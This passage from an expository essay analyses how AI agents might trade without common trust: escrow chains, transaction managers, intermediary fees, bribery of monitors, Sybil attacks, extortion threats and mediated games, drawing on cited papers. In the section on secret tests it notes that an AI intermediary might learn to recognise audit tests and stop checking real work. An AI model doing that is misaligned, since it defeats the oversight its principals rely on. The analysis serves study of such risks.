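A and C may have no such T in common. *Cross-Chain Payment Protocols with Success Guarantees* (van Glabbeek, Gramoli and Tholoniat, 2019) studies a payer, Alice, and a payee, Bob, whose accounts are at different banks or on different blockchains. One or more connectors, all called Chloe, link them. Customers and escrows alternate along the chain, so with one Chloe it runs from Alice through an escrow to Chloe, then through a second escrow to Bob. Each escrow's two customers trust it, and the model assumes no other trust. Money can move directly only between customers of the same escrow.

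In the trade, C is the payer, A is the payee and B is the connector. C and B share escrow E, and B and A share escrow F. C pays 13.5 into E, B needs 13 of its own funds to pay into F, and B keeps the difference as its commission. A and C don't have to trust B, whereas they would if B held the deposit itself.

Each escrow promises the customer who pays in that it will return either the money or a certificate by a set time. It also promises the customer waiting for payment that it will hand over the money if that customer presents the certificate before a deadline. The certificate is a statement, signed by A, that C has met its obligation to pay. A successful payment starts after E has made the first promise to C and F has made the same promise to B.

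1. C pays 13.5 into E.
2. E promises B the 13.5 if B brings the certificate in time.
3. B pays 13 into F.
4. F promises A the 13 if A brings the certificate in time.
5. A signs the certificate and sends it to F.
6. F pays A and passes the certificate to B.
7. B takes the certificate to E.
8. E pays B and passes the certificate to C.

The money travels from C to A and the certificate travels back. The impossibility proofs still apply to the chain, which replaces one exchange between strangers with two exchanges between neighbours. Each pair of neighbours has an escrow that both trust.

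E's deadline must leave B enough time to recover its money from E after paying A through F. Suppose a message takes at most 10 seconds, each participant reacts within 1 second and all clocks run at the same rate. F has to allow 21 seconds for its promise to reach A, for A to sign and for the certificate to come back. E has to allow 65 seconds, which covers those 21 seconds plus four more messages and four more reactions. Each further escrow adds 44 seconds, so in a chain of ten, the escrow nearest the payer has to allow nearly seven minutes. Deadlines need to be somewhat longer if the clocks run at different rates, and van Glabbeek and colleagues calculate how much longer.

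If A never signs, F refunds B after 21 seconds and E later refunds C. Each agent that follows the protocol is safe whatever the others do, as long as its own escrows are honest. C ends with its money or the certificate, A ends with its money or has signed nothing, and B gets back what it paid in.

This protection is weaker than a guarantee that either all the payments happen or none do. If B's machine crashes just after F has paid A, the certificate won't reach E in time. C then gets its deposit back, A keeps the 13, and B loses the money it advanced. B did not cheat, but the protocol protects only agents that follow it, and the crash stopped B from doing so. A connector therefore has to be reliably online as well as have enough money to advance the payment.

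The certificate also serves only as a receipt. To exchange money for A's results, the agents could replace the certificate with the key to an encrypted file, provided that each escrow can recognise the right key. C would still need a way to know that the file contains the correct results.

### What a chain can and cannot guarantee

The shorter *Brief Announcement* (2020) by van Glabbeek, Gramoli and Tholoniat presents the main results as three theorems. Under the first, if message delays and clock differences have known limits, there is a protocol that keeps honest agents safe, finishes within a known time and always pays A when everyone follows the rules. The eight steps above, with suitable deadlines, are such a protocol.

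*Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps* (Herlihy, 2018) describes swaps in which several parties exchange assets, such as bitcoin and ether, across blockchains. If everyone conforms, everyone receives the agreed assets. No group of cheats can leave a conforming party worse off, and no group has an incentive to cheat. According to van Glabbeek and colleagues, these swaps also depend on known limits to delay.

The second theorem is that no protocol can do the same when the limits are unknown, even if it may take any amount of time to finish. Suppose F has paid A and B now holds the certificate. E can't have paid B yet, since B could then keep both the money and the certificate. B might be dishonest and never send the certificate, or B might send it at once and the network might delay it for a very long time. Nobody else can tell these two cases apart. In the first, C must not wait forever, so E eventually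 has to refund it. E will then do the same in the second, and an honest B loses its 13. Any protocol must therefore sometimes leave C waiting forever or make an honest connector lose money.

In practice, agents can choose a limit so long that messages almost never exceed it. With a limit of an hour, E's deadline is about six hours, and the payer's deadline in a chain of ten is about 38 hours. But deposits may stay locked up for that long when a payment fails. A long limit also doesn't protect B from deliberate delay. If C can keep B's certificate from reaching E until the deadline passes, C gets a refund on a debt that A considers settled.

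The third theorem offers a weaker guarantee but does not require known limits. It adds a transaction manager, which decides whether the payment goes ahead. When F has promised A its money, A asks the manager to commit. Any agent that loses patience can ask it to abort. The manager issues a commit certificate or an abort certificate, never both. A commit certificate entitles B to the money in E and A to the money in F, and it gives C proof that A has been paid. An abort certificate entitles C and B to refunds.

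The escrows no longer need deadlines. If B's copy of the commit certificate arrives a week late, E will still be holding B's money, because C cannot obtain an abort certificate in the meantime. However, A is sure of payment only if everyone follows the protocol and waits long enough. An agent could also abort before the manager has decided because the deal has become less attractive, for instance if the price of computing has fallen.

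### How the central verifier returns

The manager never holds any money, but it could still cause losses by issuing conflicting certificates. If it gave C an abort certificate and A a commit certificate, E would refund C, F would pay A, and B would lose 13. If it reversed the certificates, B could collect from E and take a refund from F, so C would pay and A would receive nothing. All three agents therefore have to trust the manager, including any that were using a chain because they had nobody in common to trust.

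Van Glabbeek and colleagues suggest three forms the manager could take: a single outside party, a smart contract on a blockchain that all the agents use, or a committee of notaries. A single outside party would be a central verifier, but with a smaller role than Leskelä's arbitrator, because it only has to record whether a deal went ahead and doesn't need to know anyone's intentions. The agents might find such a party more easily than a common escrow, because it needs no account in either of their payment systems. In a committee, fewer than a third of the notaries may be unreliable, so a committee of only A, B and C could not tolerate a single dishonest member.

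One technical advantage of a single manager is that it works however long messages take. A committee has to reach agreement, and the method van Glabbeek and colleagues use for this requires that message delays eventually have some limit. They also mention a system that avoids known time limits by relying on secure hardware, but reject that approach for their problem because it means trusting a third party, often the chip's maker.

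### Finding a safe order

The order of payments is obvious in a chain, but may not be in a deal with several buyers, sellers and brokers. In *Distributed Commerce Transactions*, Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina consider deals in which the agents have no intermediary they all trust, but each pair that wants to trade can find one that both trust. They divide the deal into pairwise exchanges and ask whether some order of these exchanges is safe for every agent.

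A broker, for example, might buy a document to resell and then find that the customer no longer wants it, so the customer's commitment has to come first. In the payment through two escrows, B therefore pays into F only after E has promised C's money to B. Another customer might need two documents that are useless separately. If it has to complete one purchase before the other, neither order protects it, because the second document may turn out to be unavailable after it has spent half its money.

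A safe order is a sequence of actions in which no agent risks ending up in a state it wanted to avoid, even if other agents depart from the plan. To look for one, Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina first describe who takes part, how they are connected, what each agent holds and which actions it can take. *Making Trust Explicit in Distributed Commerce Transactions* (Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina, 1996) introduces the sequencing graph, a diagram for determining whether a given exchange can take place, and an algorithm that produces a safe order when there is one. *A sound and complete algorithm for distributed commerce transactions* (Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina, 1999) gives a version that the agents can run among themselves, with a proof that it never produces an unsafe order and always finds a safe one if any exists. This version can also handle deadlines and pairs of agents that trust each other enough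 to deal directly.

The 1996 paper also shows that indemnities can make some unsafe deals safe. Suppose C needs computing time that costs 13 from A and a dataset that costs 2 from D, and the two together are worth 16 to C. If C buys the dataset first, A may back out and leave C with a useless dataset. A can remove this risk by depositing 2 with an intermediary that C trusts, which pays the 2 to C if C offers the 13 on time and A does not deliver. C can then safely buy the dataset before the computing time. If A intends to deliver, it gives up only the use of the 2 for a while. If C bought the computing time first, D would have to deposit 13 to protect C in the same way. The deposit is therefore smaller when C buys the cheaper item first and the seller of the more expensive item provides the indemnity.

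The algorithm's safety standard rules out any order that exposes an honest agent to a loss, however unlikely. An agent that would accept C's unsecured promise at a probability of 0.77 should also accept some orders that the algorithm rejects. Ketchpel and Garcia-Molina leave such calculated risks to later work. Their algorithm shows which deals require agents to trust only the intermediaries, and agents can use guarantees or their own judgement for the rest.

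### What escrow cannot hold

An escrow can release money on a condition only if it can check whether the condition holds. Money and digital signatures are easy to check, and so is standard software if a trusted source has published its fingerprint. But as Pagnia and colleagues point out, a phrase such as "high performance" is too vague for any formal check, and a complete description of an item is often impossible or very laborious to write.

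The agents could write their own checks, but this creates new ways to cheat. C might give the escrow a program that is supposed to test A's results but secretly sends them to C and then reports that they failed. C would have the results without paying. The escrow can prevent this by running the program in isolation, or by allowing only checks from its own library. If A knew that the program only looked for certain keywords, it could also cheat by delivering nonsense that contained them.

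Lateness is even harder to judge. If A promises results by Friday and C says they arrived on Saturday, a trustee often can't tell whether C is lying, because only the receiver knows when a message arrived. Pagnia and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware on the receiver's machine could solve this, but their own protocols don't cover time-sensitive items.

The difficulties above concern recognising a delivery, but some of the promises that matter most to powerful agents involve no delivery, such as a promise by C not to attack A's servers or not to build a certain weapon. In an ordinary exchange, a trustee can sometimes supply a missing item or revoke one it should not have released, but it cannot refrain on C's behalf or undo an attack.

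C could deposit a bond of 100 that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. The escrow would then hold an asset, but the asset is not what A wanted from the deal, and someone would still have to decide whether C has attacked. Unlike a payment, C's good conduct leaves no record that would prove it, because a secret project in an uninspected data centre looks the same from outside as no project. The escrow can't rely on the word of either party, since A could make a false accusation to claim the bond and C could deny a real breach to keep it. It needs a judge who can find out what C has been doing, which for a broad promise means inspecting everything C controls.

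The bond also has no natural end date. The escrow can release a payment once A has delivered, but a promise never to attack lasts as long as C exists. If C gets its bond back after a year, it loses its reason to keep the promise. If the bond stays locked up, C loses what it could have earned with the money every year. Like the relationships behind a guarantee, the bond must also be worth more than C would gain by breaking the promise. If an attack would give C control of everything A owns, C may not have enough to deposit, and A might no longer exist to claim the bond.

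Agents can sometimes turn a promise of restraint into something an escrow can hold. If C needs a particular set of machines to build the weapon, it could give the escrow one of the two keys required to operate them. The escrow could then withhold its key from any job that would break the promise, and would not have to judge C's conduct afterwards. But it would have to examine every job C wanted to run on those machines, and the arrangement would fail if C could obtain other machines unnoticed.

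## What intermediaries are paid and why they might lie

In the payment through two escrows, B advanced 13 of its own money and kept 0.5 as a commission. The protocol does not set the commission, so B can ask for much more if A and C cannot trade without it. A high commission may leave A too little to justify the risk of trading, but B has little to lose by lying if the commission is low.

### How the agents might divide the surplus

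The Myerson value is a rule for dividing a joint gain among agents when some of them can deal with each other only through others. Selçuk and Suzuki explain in *An Axiomatization of the Myerson Value* that it is the Shapley value of a restricted game, in which agents can earn something together only if links within their group connect them. The Shapley value pays each agent the average amount that its arrival would add to the group's earnings if agents arrived one at a time in random order. Leskelä thinks that the Myerson value corresponds reasonably well to networks in which only some agents can communicate credibly.

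The trade in computing time creates a surplus of 6. If B is the only connection between A and C, the group earns nothing until all three arrive, so whoever arrives last adds the full 6. Each agent is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 2. *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, reaches the same equal split between the owner of a left glove, the owner of a right glove, and the agent through whom they must sell the pair.

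Now suppose that D also connects A and C. B adds something only if A and C have already arrived and D has not, which happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders. B and D therefore get 0.5 each, and A and C get 2.5 each. If A and C have a direct link, B never adds anything, so it gets nothing.

| Connection between A and C | Each intermediary gets | A and C each get | Probability of payment A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
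| Direct link | 0 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Three rival intermediaries | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.79 |
| Two rival intermediaries | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| One intermediary | 2 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Two intermediaries in one chain | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 |

Myerson proved in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* that only one rule of this kind is fair, meaning that any two agents gain equally from the link between them. For example, if A and B cut their link while D is still available, A's payoff drops from 2.5 to 2 and B's from 0.5 to 0. But a new link can hurt a third agent. When A and C form a direct link, each gains 1 and B loses 2. B therefore has a reason to keep its customers from knowing each other, and a protocol that doesn't require A to know who C is makes that easier.

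Agents would not necessarily agree on the fair shares. Two equally good intermediaries might undercut each other until their fees barely covered their costs, while a sole intermediary that could make a final offer might demand nearly all of the 6. The basic rule also treats all links alike. *Values of games with weighted graphs* (González–Arangüena, Manuel and del Pozo, 2014) extends it to links that differ, for instance in capacity, which would suit guarantees better.

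### What the fee does to the trade

If B is the only intermediary, C could pay 12 to A and 2 to B, so that each of the three gains 2. A then needs the probability of payment to be at least 10/12, or 0.83. A chain of two links that each hold with probability 0.9 gives only 0.81, so B's fee makes the trade no longer worthwhile for A, as it was when B charged nothing. If D competes with B, A gains 2.5 and needs a probability of only 0.80, which the same chain provides.

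The timing of the fee matters too. Suppose C is to pay A 13 and A pays B's fee of 1 in advance. A still keeps 2 if all goes well, but now loses 11 if C defaults, so A needs a probability of 0.85 that C will pay.

B's fee doesn't have to prevent the trade. At a probability of 0.81, A would accept 2.35, which leaves 3.65 for B and C to share. The Myerson value doesn't give this solution because it treats the 6 as certain, although A alone bears the risk that C won't pay. A sensible B would accept less than 2, or take on some of the risk by guaranteeing part of the payment.

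### Bribes

A dishonest C gains 16 by taking the computing time and never paying. It can offer B far more than the honest fee of 2 for a good reference. For this reason, Karlan and colleagues would have A believe B only if B would lose at least as much by lying as C stands to gain.

A could instead offer B a reward for exposing bad customers. Strulovici (2021) works out how large such a reward must be in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*. A monitor that discovers wrongdoing can sell its silence for as much as the culprit would lose by exposure. The reward must be at least that large to prevent this, and larger if the monitor might later face a false accusation itself. C would lose 16 if exposed, so A must pay B at least 16 for each bad customer it reports. If one customer in ten is bad, that averages 1.6 per customer, which A might be able to afford.

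A reward of 16 also tempts B to accuse honest customers. A then needs D to check B's accusations, and D's reward has to exceed the penalty B faces, because B would otherwise bribe D to avoid it. Someone then has to check D. Strulovici proves that such a chain cannot work when four conditions hold together: investigations sometimes miss guilt, neighbouring monitors can bribe each other, no monitor values honesty for its own sake, and rewards have an upper limit. The required rewards grow by at least some minimum percentage from each monitor to the next, so they eventually exceed the limit. The monitor at that point has no reason to investigate, so the one before it can make false accusations without risking a penalty, and the same failure then occurs at each earlier monitor, back to B.

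The growth can be very slow. If an investigation costs 1 and misses guilt a fifth of the time, and no reward can exceed 20, the proof requires rewards to rise by only about 1% per monitor. Rewards that start at 1 would reach the limit after about 300 monitors. Nobody would build a chain that long, and real agents may not reason that far ahead. But a shorter chain has the same weakness, because nobody checks its last monitor.

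Two of the conditions may not hold among AI agents. First, D won't miss a lie if a signed log or a cryptographic proof can settle B's accusation for certain, though this works only for what C has done, not for what it intends to do. Second, a final monitor that was honest for its own sake could keep the others honest. Strulovici concludes that institutions need ethical behaviour. A developer might be able to train that into an agent, but A would still need a way to tell whether the training had worked.

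A guarantee deals with the bribe more simply. If B has guaranteed the full 13 and C defaults, B and C together pay 13 for computing time worth 16, as they would in an honest trade. So they gain nothing by colluding, provided B pays.

### Secret tests

A can also check B's work by sending it customers whose reliability A already knows. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, explains the idea with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to compare the till with each night's bills. If she pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob can report one without looking, and if she pays a bonus for finding none, he can report that without looking too. A flat wage also gives him no reason to look. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights Bob gets his wage only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. He then has to count the money to know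 what to report. US airport security uses similar tests, such as superimposing images of bombs on inspectors' screens.

Rahman's payment formula can be adapted to the trade. Suppose a proper check costs B 1 unit, one request in ten is a test, and one test customer in ten is a known defaulter. A pays B slightly more than 11.1 units for approving a sound test customer, slightly more than 100 for rejecting a bad one, and nothing otherwise. If B always approves, or always rejects, it earns about 1 unit per request on average. If it checks every customer, it earns about 2 and spends 1 on the check. Because each payment is slightly above the figure given, checking leaves B with slightly more.

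This costs A about 2 per request, as much as B's Myerson share. A must also commit to the right answers beforehand, perhaps by depositing them under seal, because otherwise it could change them to avoid paying B.

Rahman acknowledges that collusion can defeat the scheme. If a test customer reveals itself to B, B can collect the payment without checking. If every test customer does this, B can also stop checking real customers, which saves it ten checks for each test, so B would pay up to 10 for each tip. An AI intermediary might also learn to recognise the tests on its own.

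B may instead collude with A against C. If B has inspected C closely enough to know that C would pay up to 16, B can sell this information to A, which can then raise its price from 13 to nearly 16. C can guard against this with the hidden-model proofs described earlier, but B then learns less about C's reliability.

### The law merchant

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask how medieval merchants could trade with strangers they might never meet again. Reputation would keep merchants honest if they all knew each other's records, but keeping everyone informed would cost too much in a large community. The paper's solution is a judge, the law merchant, who keeps records and settles disputes but has no power to make anyone pay. In the model, each trade goes as follows.

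1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. The two trade, and each is either honest or cheats.
3. A trader that has been cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if it paid for the enquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

Honest traders won't deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a cheat that refuses to pay loses all its future trade. Everyone benefits when traders look up their partners, but each would prefer to leave the expense to others. The condition in step 3 gives each trader a reason to pay for the enquiry, because it also buys the right to complain.

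The system works only if paying damages costs a cheat at least what it gained by cheating, but no more than its future trade is worth. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. If an honest trade earns 1, an enquiry costs Q and a trader values each trade at δ times the one before it, future trade is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). With Q at one third and δ at 0.9, that is 6. The system can then deter a trader that could make 7 by cheating instead of 1, even if a complaint costs 3 and half of any payment is lost in the transfer.

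So far we have assumed the judge is honest. A dishonest judge could threaten to report a made-up judgment unless a trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can refuse such demands if each expects that paying once will only lead to more demands. A judge that carries out its threat then loses a fee and gains nothing. In the example, this requires δ to be just over 0.909 instead of 0.9.

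The paper leaves a harder case unsolved. A trader could bribe the judge to hide an unpaid judgment, then keep cheating and refusing to pay. In the example, this would earn the trader 6.67 per trade, while the judge's fee for an honest trade is at most 0.67, so the trader could easily offer the judge more than honest trades would. A record-keeper for AI agents would face the same temptation whenever an agent would pay more to hide a default than the record-keeper earned in fees.

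The historical evidence is also in dispute. Naked Capitalism (2015) reports that the Champagne fairs, the model's main inspiration, had no private judges and relied on public courts. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) find that economic history does not support the wider view that private institutions successfully replaced public ones. Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might be a local official and mention that the fairs jailed cheats. This does not affect the mathematics, but the best-known example of enforcement without a state may have depended on public authorities.

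### Invented identities

An intermediary can use a Sybil attack to raise its fee. If B poses as two agents in one chain, the Myerson value gives each of the four apparent participants 1.5, so B collects 3 instead of 2. If B poses as four agents, it collects 4, leaving A with 1 and needing a 0.91 probability of payment. A can protect itself by comparing the total fees of different routes, regardless of how many agents claim a share, but this does not help if B controls the only route.

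False identities can also build a reputation. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation system can resist them. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of reports and not on the agents' names. Suppose B has the best score among 100 agents. C can create 100 identities and have them copy every report the real agents have made about one another. A symmetric system must then give C's copy of B the same score as B. A single public score for each agent is therefore unsafe wherever identities are easy to create.

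Scores can resist this attack if they depend on who is asking. A can start from the agents it has dealt with directly and count only the trust that flows out from them, as maximum flow does. C's copied network has no links to A's partners, so its members score zero. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) still points out a weakness in scores based on maximum flow. No false identity can score higher than its creator, but a very large number of them, each with a modest score, can together obtain far more than the creator could.

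Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, examine this problem in networks whose members do work for one another. Suppose B does 10 units of work for A, then creates three false agents and reports that each has done 10 units for B. If A extends its trust in B to all three, each can get work from A, and B can create more once their scores run out. Seuken and Parkes prove that an attacker can gain without limit if trust in one agent passes undiminished to any number of others, assuming that the scoring rule is symmetric, ignores agents with no dealings and gives nobody a reason to misreport. An earlier version of the proof, in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (2011), did not count the real work an attacker must do first. Stannat and colleagues objected to this omission, and Seuken and Parkes agreed. The 2014 version counts that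 work, but the attacker has to do it only once, however many identities it creates.

The remedy is to deduct whatever B's recommended agents receive from the trust that B has earned. B may still gain a little from false identities, but the gain is limited. Seuken and Parkes observe that credit networks go further, because B would owe for whatever its own false identities consumed.

This protection can reduce the total credit in a network, as Dandekar and colleagues noted. In *Sybilproof transitive trust protocols*, Resnick and Sami (2009) study agents that keep a trust account for each partner and use its balance to limit how much they will risk on that partner. They found that when agents also deal through chains of intermediaries, "some friction is unavoidable".

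Under a simple rule for the trade, total trust can shrink even when deals are profitable on average. After a successful deal, A gains 3 and raises B's balance by 3. B does not raise C's balance, because it has only A's word that C paid, and A and C might be the same agent. After a default, A lowers B's balance by 10, in case B and C are the same agent, and B lowers C's by 10. A success therefore adds 3 to the total, and a default removes 20. At the original price of 13, A profits on average if C pays with a probability above 0.77, but total trust grows on average only if the probability is above 0.87. Between these probabilities, deals are profitable on average but tend to leave the network less able to make later ones.

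Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that no reputation system can be widely applicable, free of trusted parties and fully resistant to Sybil attacks at once, so they try to limit what an attacker can gain. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), a draft internet standard for logging agents' actions and delegating authority, offers a choice between their method and maximum flow.

### Honesty while the stakes are low

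An intermediary can also be honest for years and then give up its reputation for a bribe. If B earns 2 per trade, a bribe of 16 equals the fees from eight trades, so B should refuse it if it would lose more than eight future trades by being exposed. If competition with D has cut B's fee to 0.5, B would have to expect to lose more than 32 trades. The competition that makes the trade affordable for A therefore also lowers the bribe needed to corrupt B. An unusually large trade makes corruption more tempting too, because it can support a larger bribe. If everything in one trade is ten times its usual size, the bribe could reach 160, which equals 80 ordinary fees of 2.

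A could refuse to rely on B's word for any deal worth more than the fees B expects to earn in the future. But then A couldn't use B for the largest deals, where A most needs help. A could also hold back B's fees and pay them only after a long clean record. This gives B more to lose, but B has to wait for its money and can still cheat once A has paid.

Publishing everything B does may not solve the problem either. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023), in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency*, model a regulator that decides how much to disclose about a monitor. They find that reputational concern motivates the monitor most when its reputation is neither very good nor very bad. Verifiable disclosure destroys this motive, and the regulator does better to release information after random delays or with some noise. If the same holds for AI intermediaries, complete public logs could make them easier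 to audit but give them less reason to protect their reputations.

### Promises and threats

C might also ask B to help it threaten A, for example to disrupt A's servers unless A pays C 5. Leskelä argues that agents will be able to commit more easily to promises than to threats, because many ways of verifying an intention need some cooperation from the other side. Someone who stands to gain from a promise will cooperate, but the target of a threat can refuse. In Leskelä's example, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages.

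The intermediary's pay also favors honest trades over threats. An honest trade creates a surplus of 6, from which A and C can pay B. A threat creates no surplus, since C gains only the 5 that A loses. C would pay B up to 5 to confirm the threat, and A would pay up to 5 to prevent this, so neither can clearly outbid the other. But confirming the threat would also risk B's future business with A, so an intermediary that depends on A's trust has good reason to refuse.

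Leskelä's argument is weaker if B is willing to cooperate with C. B and C can do the verification themselves, and B can then tell A that C means what it says. If A trusts B, A learns that the threat is credible without agreeing to anything. To avoid this, A would have to close its information channel, as agents can in DiGiovanni's model.

DiGiovanni warns that closing a channel to avoid threats is risky. C might bind itself to attack unless A pays it 5, and close its own channel before learning that A has closed its channel. Suppose that A would lose 50 in an attack, and that C would certainly make the threat if A were listening. A loses 5 if it listens and pays, or an expected 50q if it doesn't listen, where q is the probability that C has bound itself anyway. Closing the channel is therefore better for A only if q is below 0.1. A would also miss any promises sent through the channel, including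 news that C had deposited its payment.

Some threats need no intermediary. Leskelä makes an exception for "dumber mechanisms", simple automatic devices that anyone can understand from the outside, such as the nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to retaliate on sensor input alone. The target does not have to cooperate, but it must know that the device exists, and the Soviet Union told outsiders little about its own. An AI agent could use a public smart contract in a similar way. C might deposit 20 and forfeit it if A refuses to pay and C then fails to attack. A could read the contract without B's help. The contract would need reliable evidence of an attack, but a server failure that everyone can see is easier to establish than the quality of a computation.

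Simple devices suit destructive threats better than complicated trades, whose conditions they can rarely express. They are also dangerous to everyone involved, because they respond to whatever their sensors detect. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have led to mistaken near-launches of nuclear weapons. Intermediaries that refuse to carry threats can prevent threats that depend on a judgement of C's intentions, but not threats that C can build into a machine.

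Leskelä hopes that a central arbitrator could adopt a minimal rule against aggression, so that nobody could use the arbitrator for extortion. In a network, each intermediary would have to adopt the rule, and C would need only one that hadn't and that A still trusted. The rule would also have to allow the penalties that support ordinary promises. B pays A's claim partly because A would otherwise stop dealing with B, and C deposits money that it knows it may lose. These are threats too, but B and C accept them in advance because they want others to believe their promises.

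## Replacing the verifier with a committee or a shared ledger

A payment through two escrows needs a transaction manager when nobody knows how long messages might take. If there is nobody A, B and C all trust with that job, they could try to do it themselves, either as a committee or through a program on a shared ledger. Game theorists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail when this is possible.

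### What a mediator adds to a game

In game theory, a mediator collects messages from the players before they act and sends each player a recommendation, which the player may ignore. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two owners choose how their negotiating agents, A and C, will communicate. A's owner prefers ordinary language, and C's owner prefers a structured format that takes less computation to process. If they choose differently, the agents misunderstand each other and each side loses 2.

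| | C uses ordinary language | C uses the structured format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses ordinary language** | A gains 5, C gains 3 | each loses 2 |
| **A uses the structured format** | each loses 2 | A gains 3, C gains 5 |

Once both expect the same format, neither wants to switch, but they have no basis for expecting one rather than the other. If they choose at random, the only equilibrium is for each to pick its own favourite with probability 7/12. They then fail to match slightly more than half the time, and each can expect a gain of about 0.9. A mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both. Each would then expect to gain 4, and neither would want to ignore the recommendation, because switching alone turns a gain of 3 or 5 into a loss of 2. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

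A and C don't need a mediator to toss a coin. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) note that players could all consult the same natural source of randomness, such as tomorrow's rainfall in an agreed city. A mediator that keeps secrets is harder to replace. In one of their examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. A trusted mediator could report the army's strength without revealing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton get a similar result without a mediator, using programs that read each other and disclose information only to a program that is committed not to exploit it. They acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities.

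Neither kind of mediator would make the trade in computing time work, because C still does better by keeping the 13 even if a mediator recommends that it pay. Agents that replace such a mediator with messages can therefore gain coordination and secrecy, but making C's promise credible requires something more, such as control over C's deposit.

### Replacing the mediator with messages

A and C can toss the coin themselves. Each picks 0 or 1, they announce their picks at the same moment, and they use ordinary language if the picks match. Either of them can make the toss fair by picking at random. But if they speak in turn, the second speaker can choose the result. *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (Wang, Rane and Ishwar, 2013) shows that whether players speak simultaneously or in turn also determines which random outcomes they can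 generate securely in other games.

Cryptography can remove the advantage of speaking second. Each agent first sends a hash of its pick combined with a long random number, and reveals the pick and the number only after it has received the other's hash. C could still refuse to reveal its pick once it knows it has lost, so the agents also need a rule that whoever refuses loses the toss. This rule is self-enforcing because if C refuses, A uses ordinary language, and C then does best to use it too.

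Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, work out in general when messages can replace a mediator. They consider n players who each act once, at the same time. Up to k players may collude for their own gain, and up to t others may do anything, because they are faulty or malicious or have unknown goals. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, illustrates such players with a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella, where almost 70% of users shared nothing, as self-interest would suggest, but the most active 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

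The aim is an equilibrium in which the t unpredictable players cannot make anyone else worse off, and no group of k can all gain by deviating, even with the help of those t. The number of players this takes depends on what else they have:

| Players needed | What the players need | What they achieve | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 1, t = 1 | k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 3k + 3t | private channels between each pair | the mediator's exact effect, in a fixed number of rounds | 4 | 7 | 10 |
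| more than 2k + 3t | also known payoffs and a punishment | the exact effect, in a number of rounds that varies | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| more than 2k + 2t | a way to broadcast to everyone | nearly the same effect | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| more than k + 3t | cryptography | nearly the same effect, sometimes slowly | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| more than k + t | cryptography and known public keys | nearly the same effect, sometimes slowly | 2 | 3 | 4 |

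A punishment here is any way the other players can act that leaves cheats worse off than if they had cooperated. "Nearly" means a cheat may still gain something, but the players can make that gain as small as they like. Below each threshold, the method fails in at least one game, though it may still work in others.

Abraham and colleagues use a game about a secret to show why a small group cannot always finish in a fixed number of rounds. Three players each hold part of a secret number. A player gets 1 if all three learn the number, gets 2 if it learns the number but someone else does not, and loses 3 if it fails to learn the number. Suppose everyone knows the exchange will end after ten rounds. The last piece of information has to arrive in some round, and a player can withhold its own message in that round while still receiving the others'. Punishment is then useless because the cheat already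 knows the secret. The same difficulty prevented A and C from swapping a file for money. Here, the players can avoid it by letting chance decide when the exchange ends, so that a player who goes silent usually does so before learning the secret.

All these figures assume a shared clock. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) finds that without one, even 4(k + t) players are sometimes too few. A group that has to tolerate one self-interested player and one malicious one then needs nine members instead of seven. Players may also be unwilling to carry out a punishment when the time comes. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) shows that, if nobody is malicious, more than 3k players are enough for a stricter equilibrium, in which every move is still rational after someone has cheated.

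Only the result in the last row of the table tolerates a malicious member in a group of three, but it requires everyone to know everyone else's public key. Abraham and colleagues accept that this moves trust from the mediator to whoever certifies the keys. They argue that people who often form new groups may find such a system easier to use and more trustworthy than a mediator. As with certificate authorities, any advantage depends on how many certifiers they have to trust.

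### Why a committee of three cannot tolerate one cheat

Several of these thresholds come from the problem of getting a committee to agree when some members lie. Pease, Shostak and Lamport's *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* disproved the common assumption that three processors could reach agreement if one was faulty. Their later paper, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, explained the result using generals who must agree whether to attack, and the problem became known as Byzantine agreement.

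Suppose three notaries, P, Q and R, act as the transaction manager for the two escrows. P announces "commit" or "abort", and Q and R tell each other what they heard, all in unsigned messages. The honest notaries must all make the same decision, and if P is honest, it must be the one P announced.

1. In one possible case, P is honest and tells both of the others "commit". R is dishonest and tells Q that P said "abort". Q has to commit, because P is honest.
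2. In another case, P is dishonest and tells Q "commit" and R "abort". R truthfully tells Q that P said "abort". Q has received the same messages as before, so it commits again.
3. In this second case, R has heard "abort" from P and is told by Q that P said "commit". For all R knows, P is honest and Q is lying, so R has to abort.

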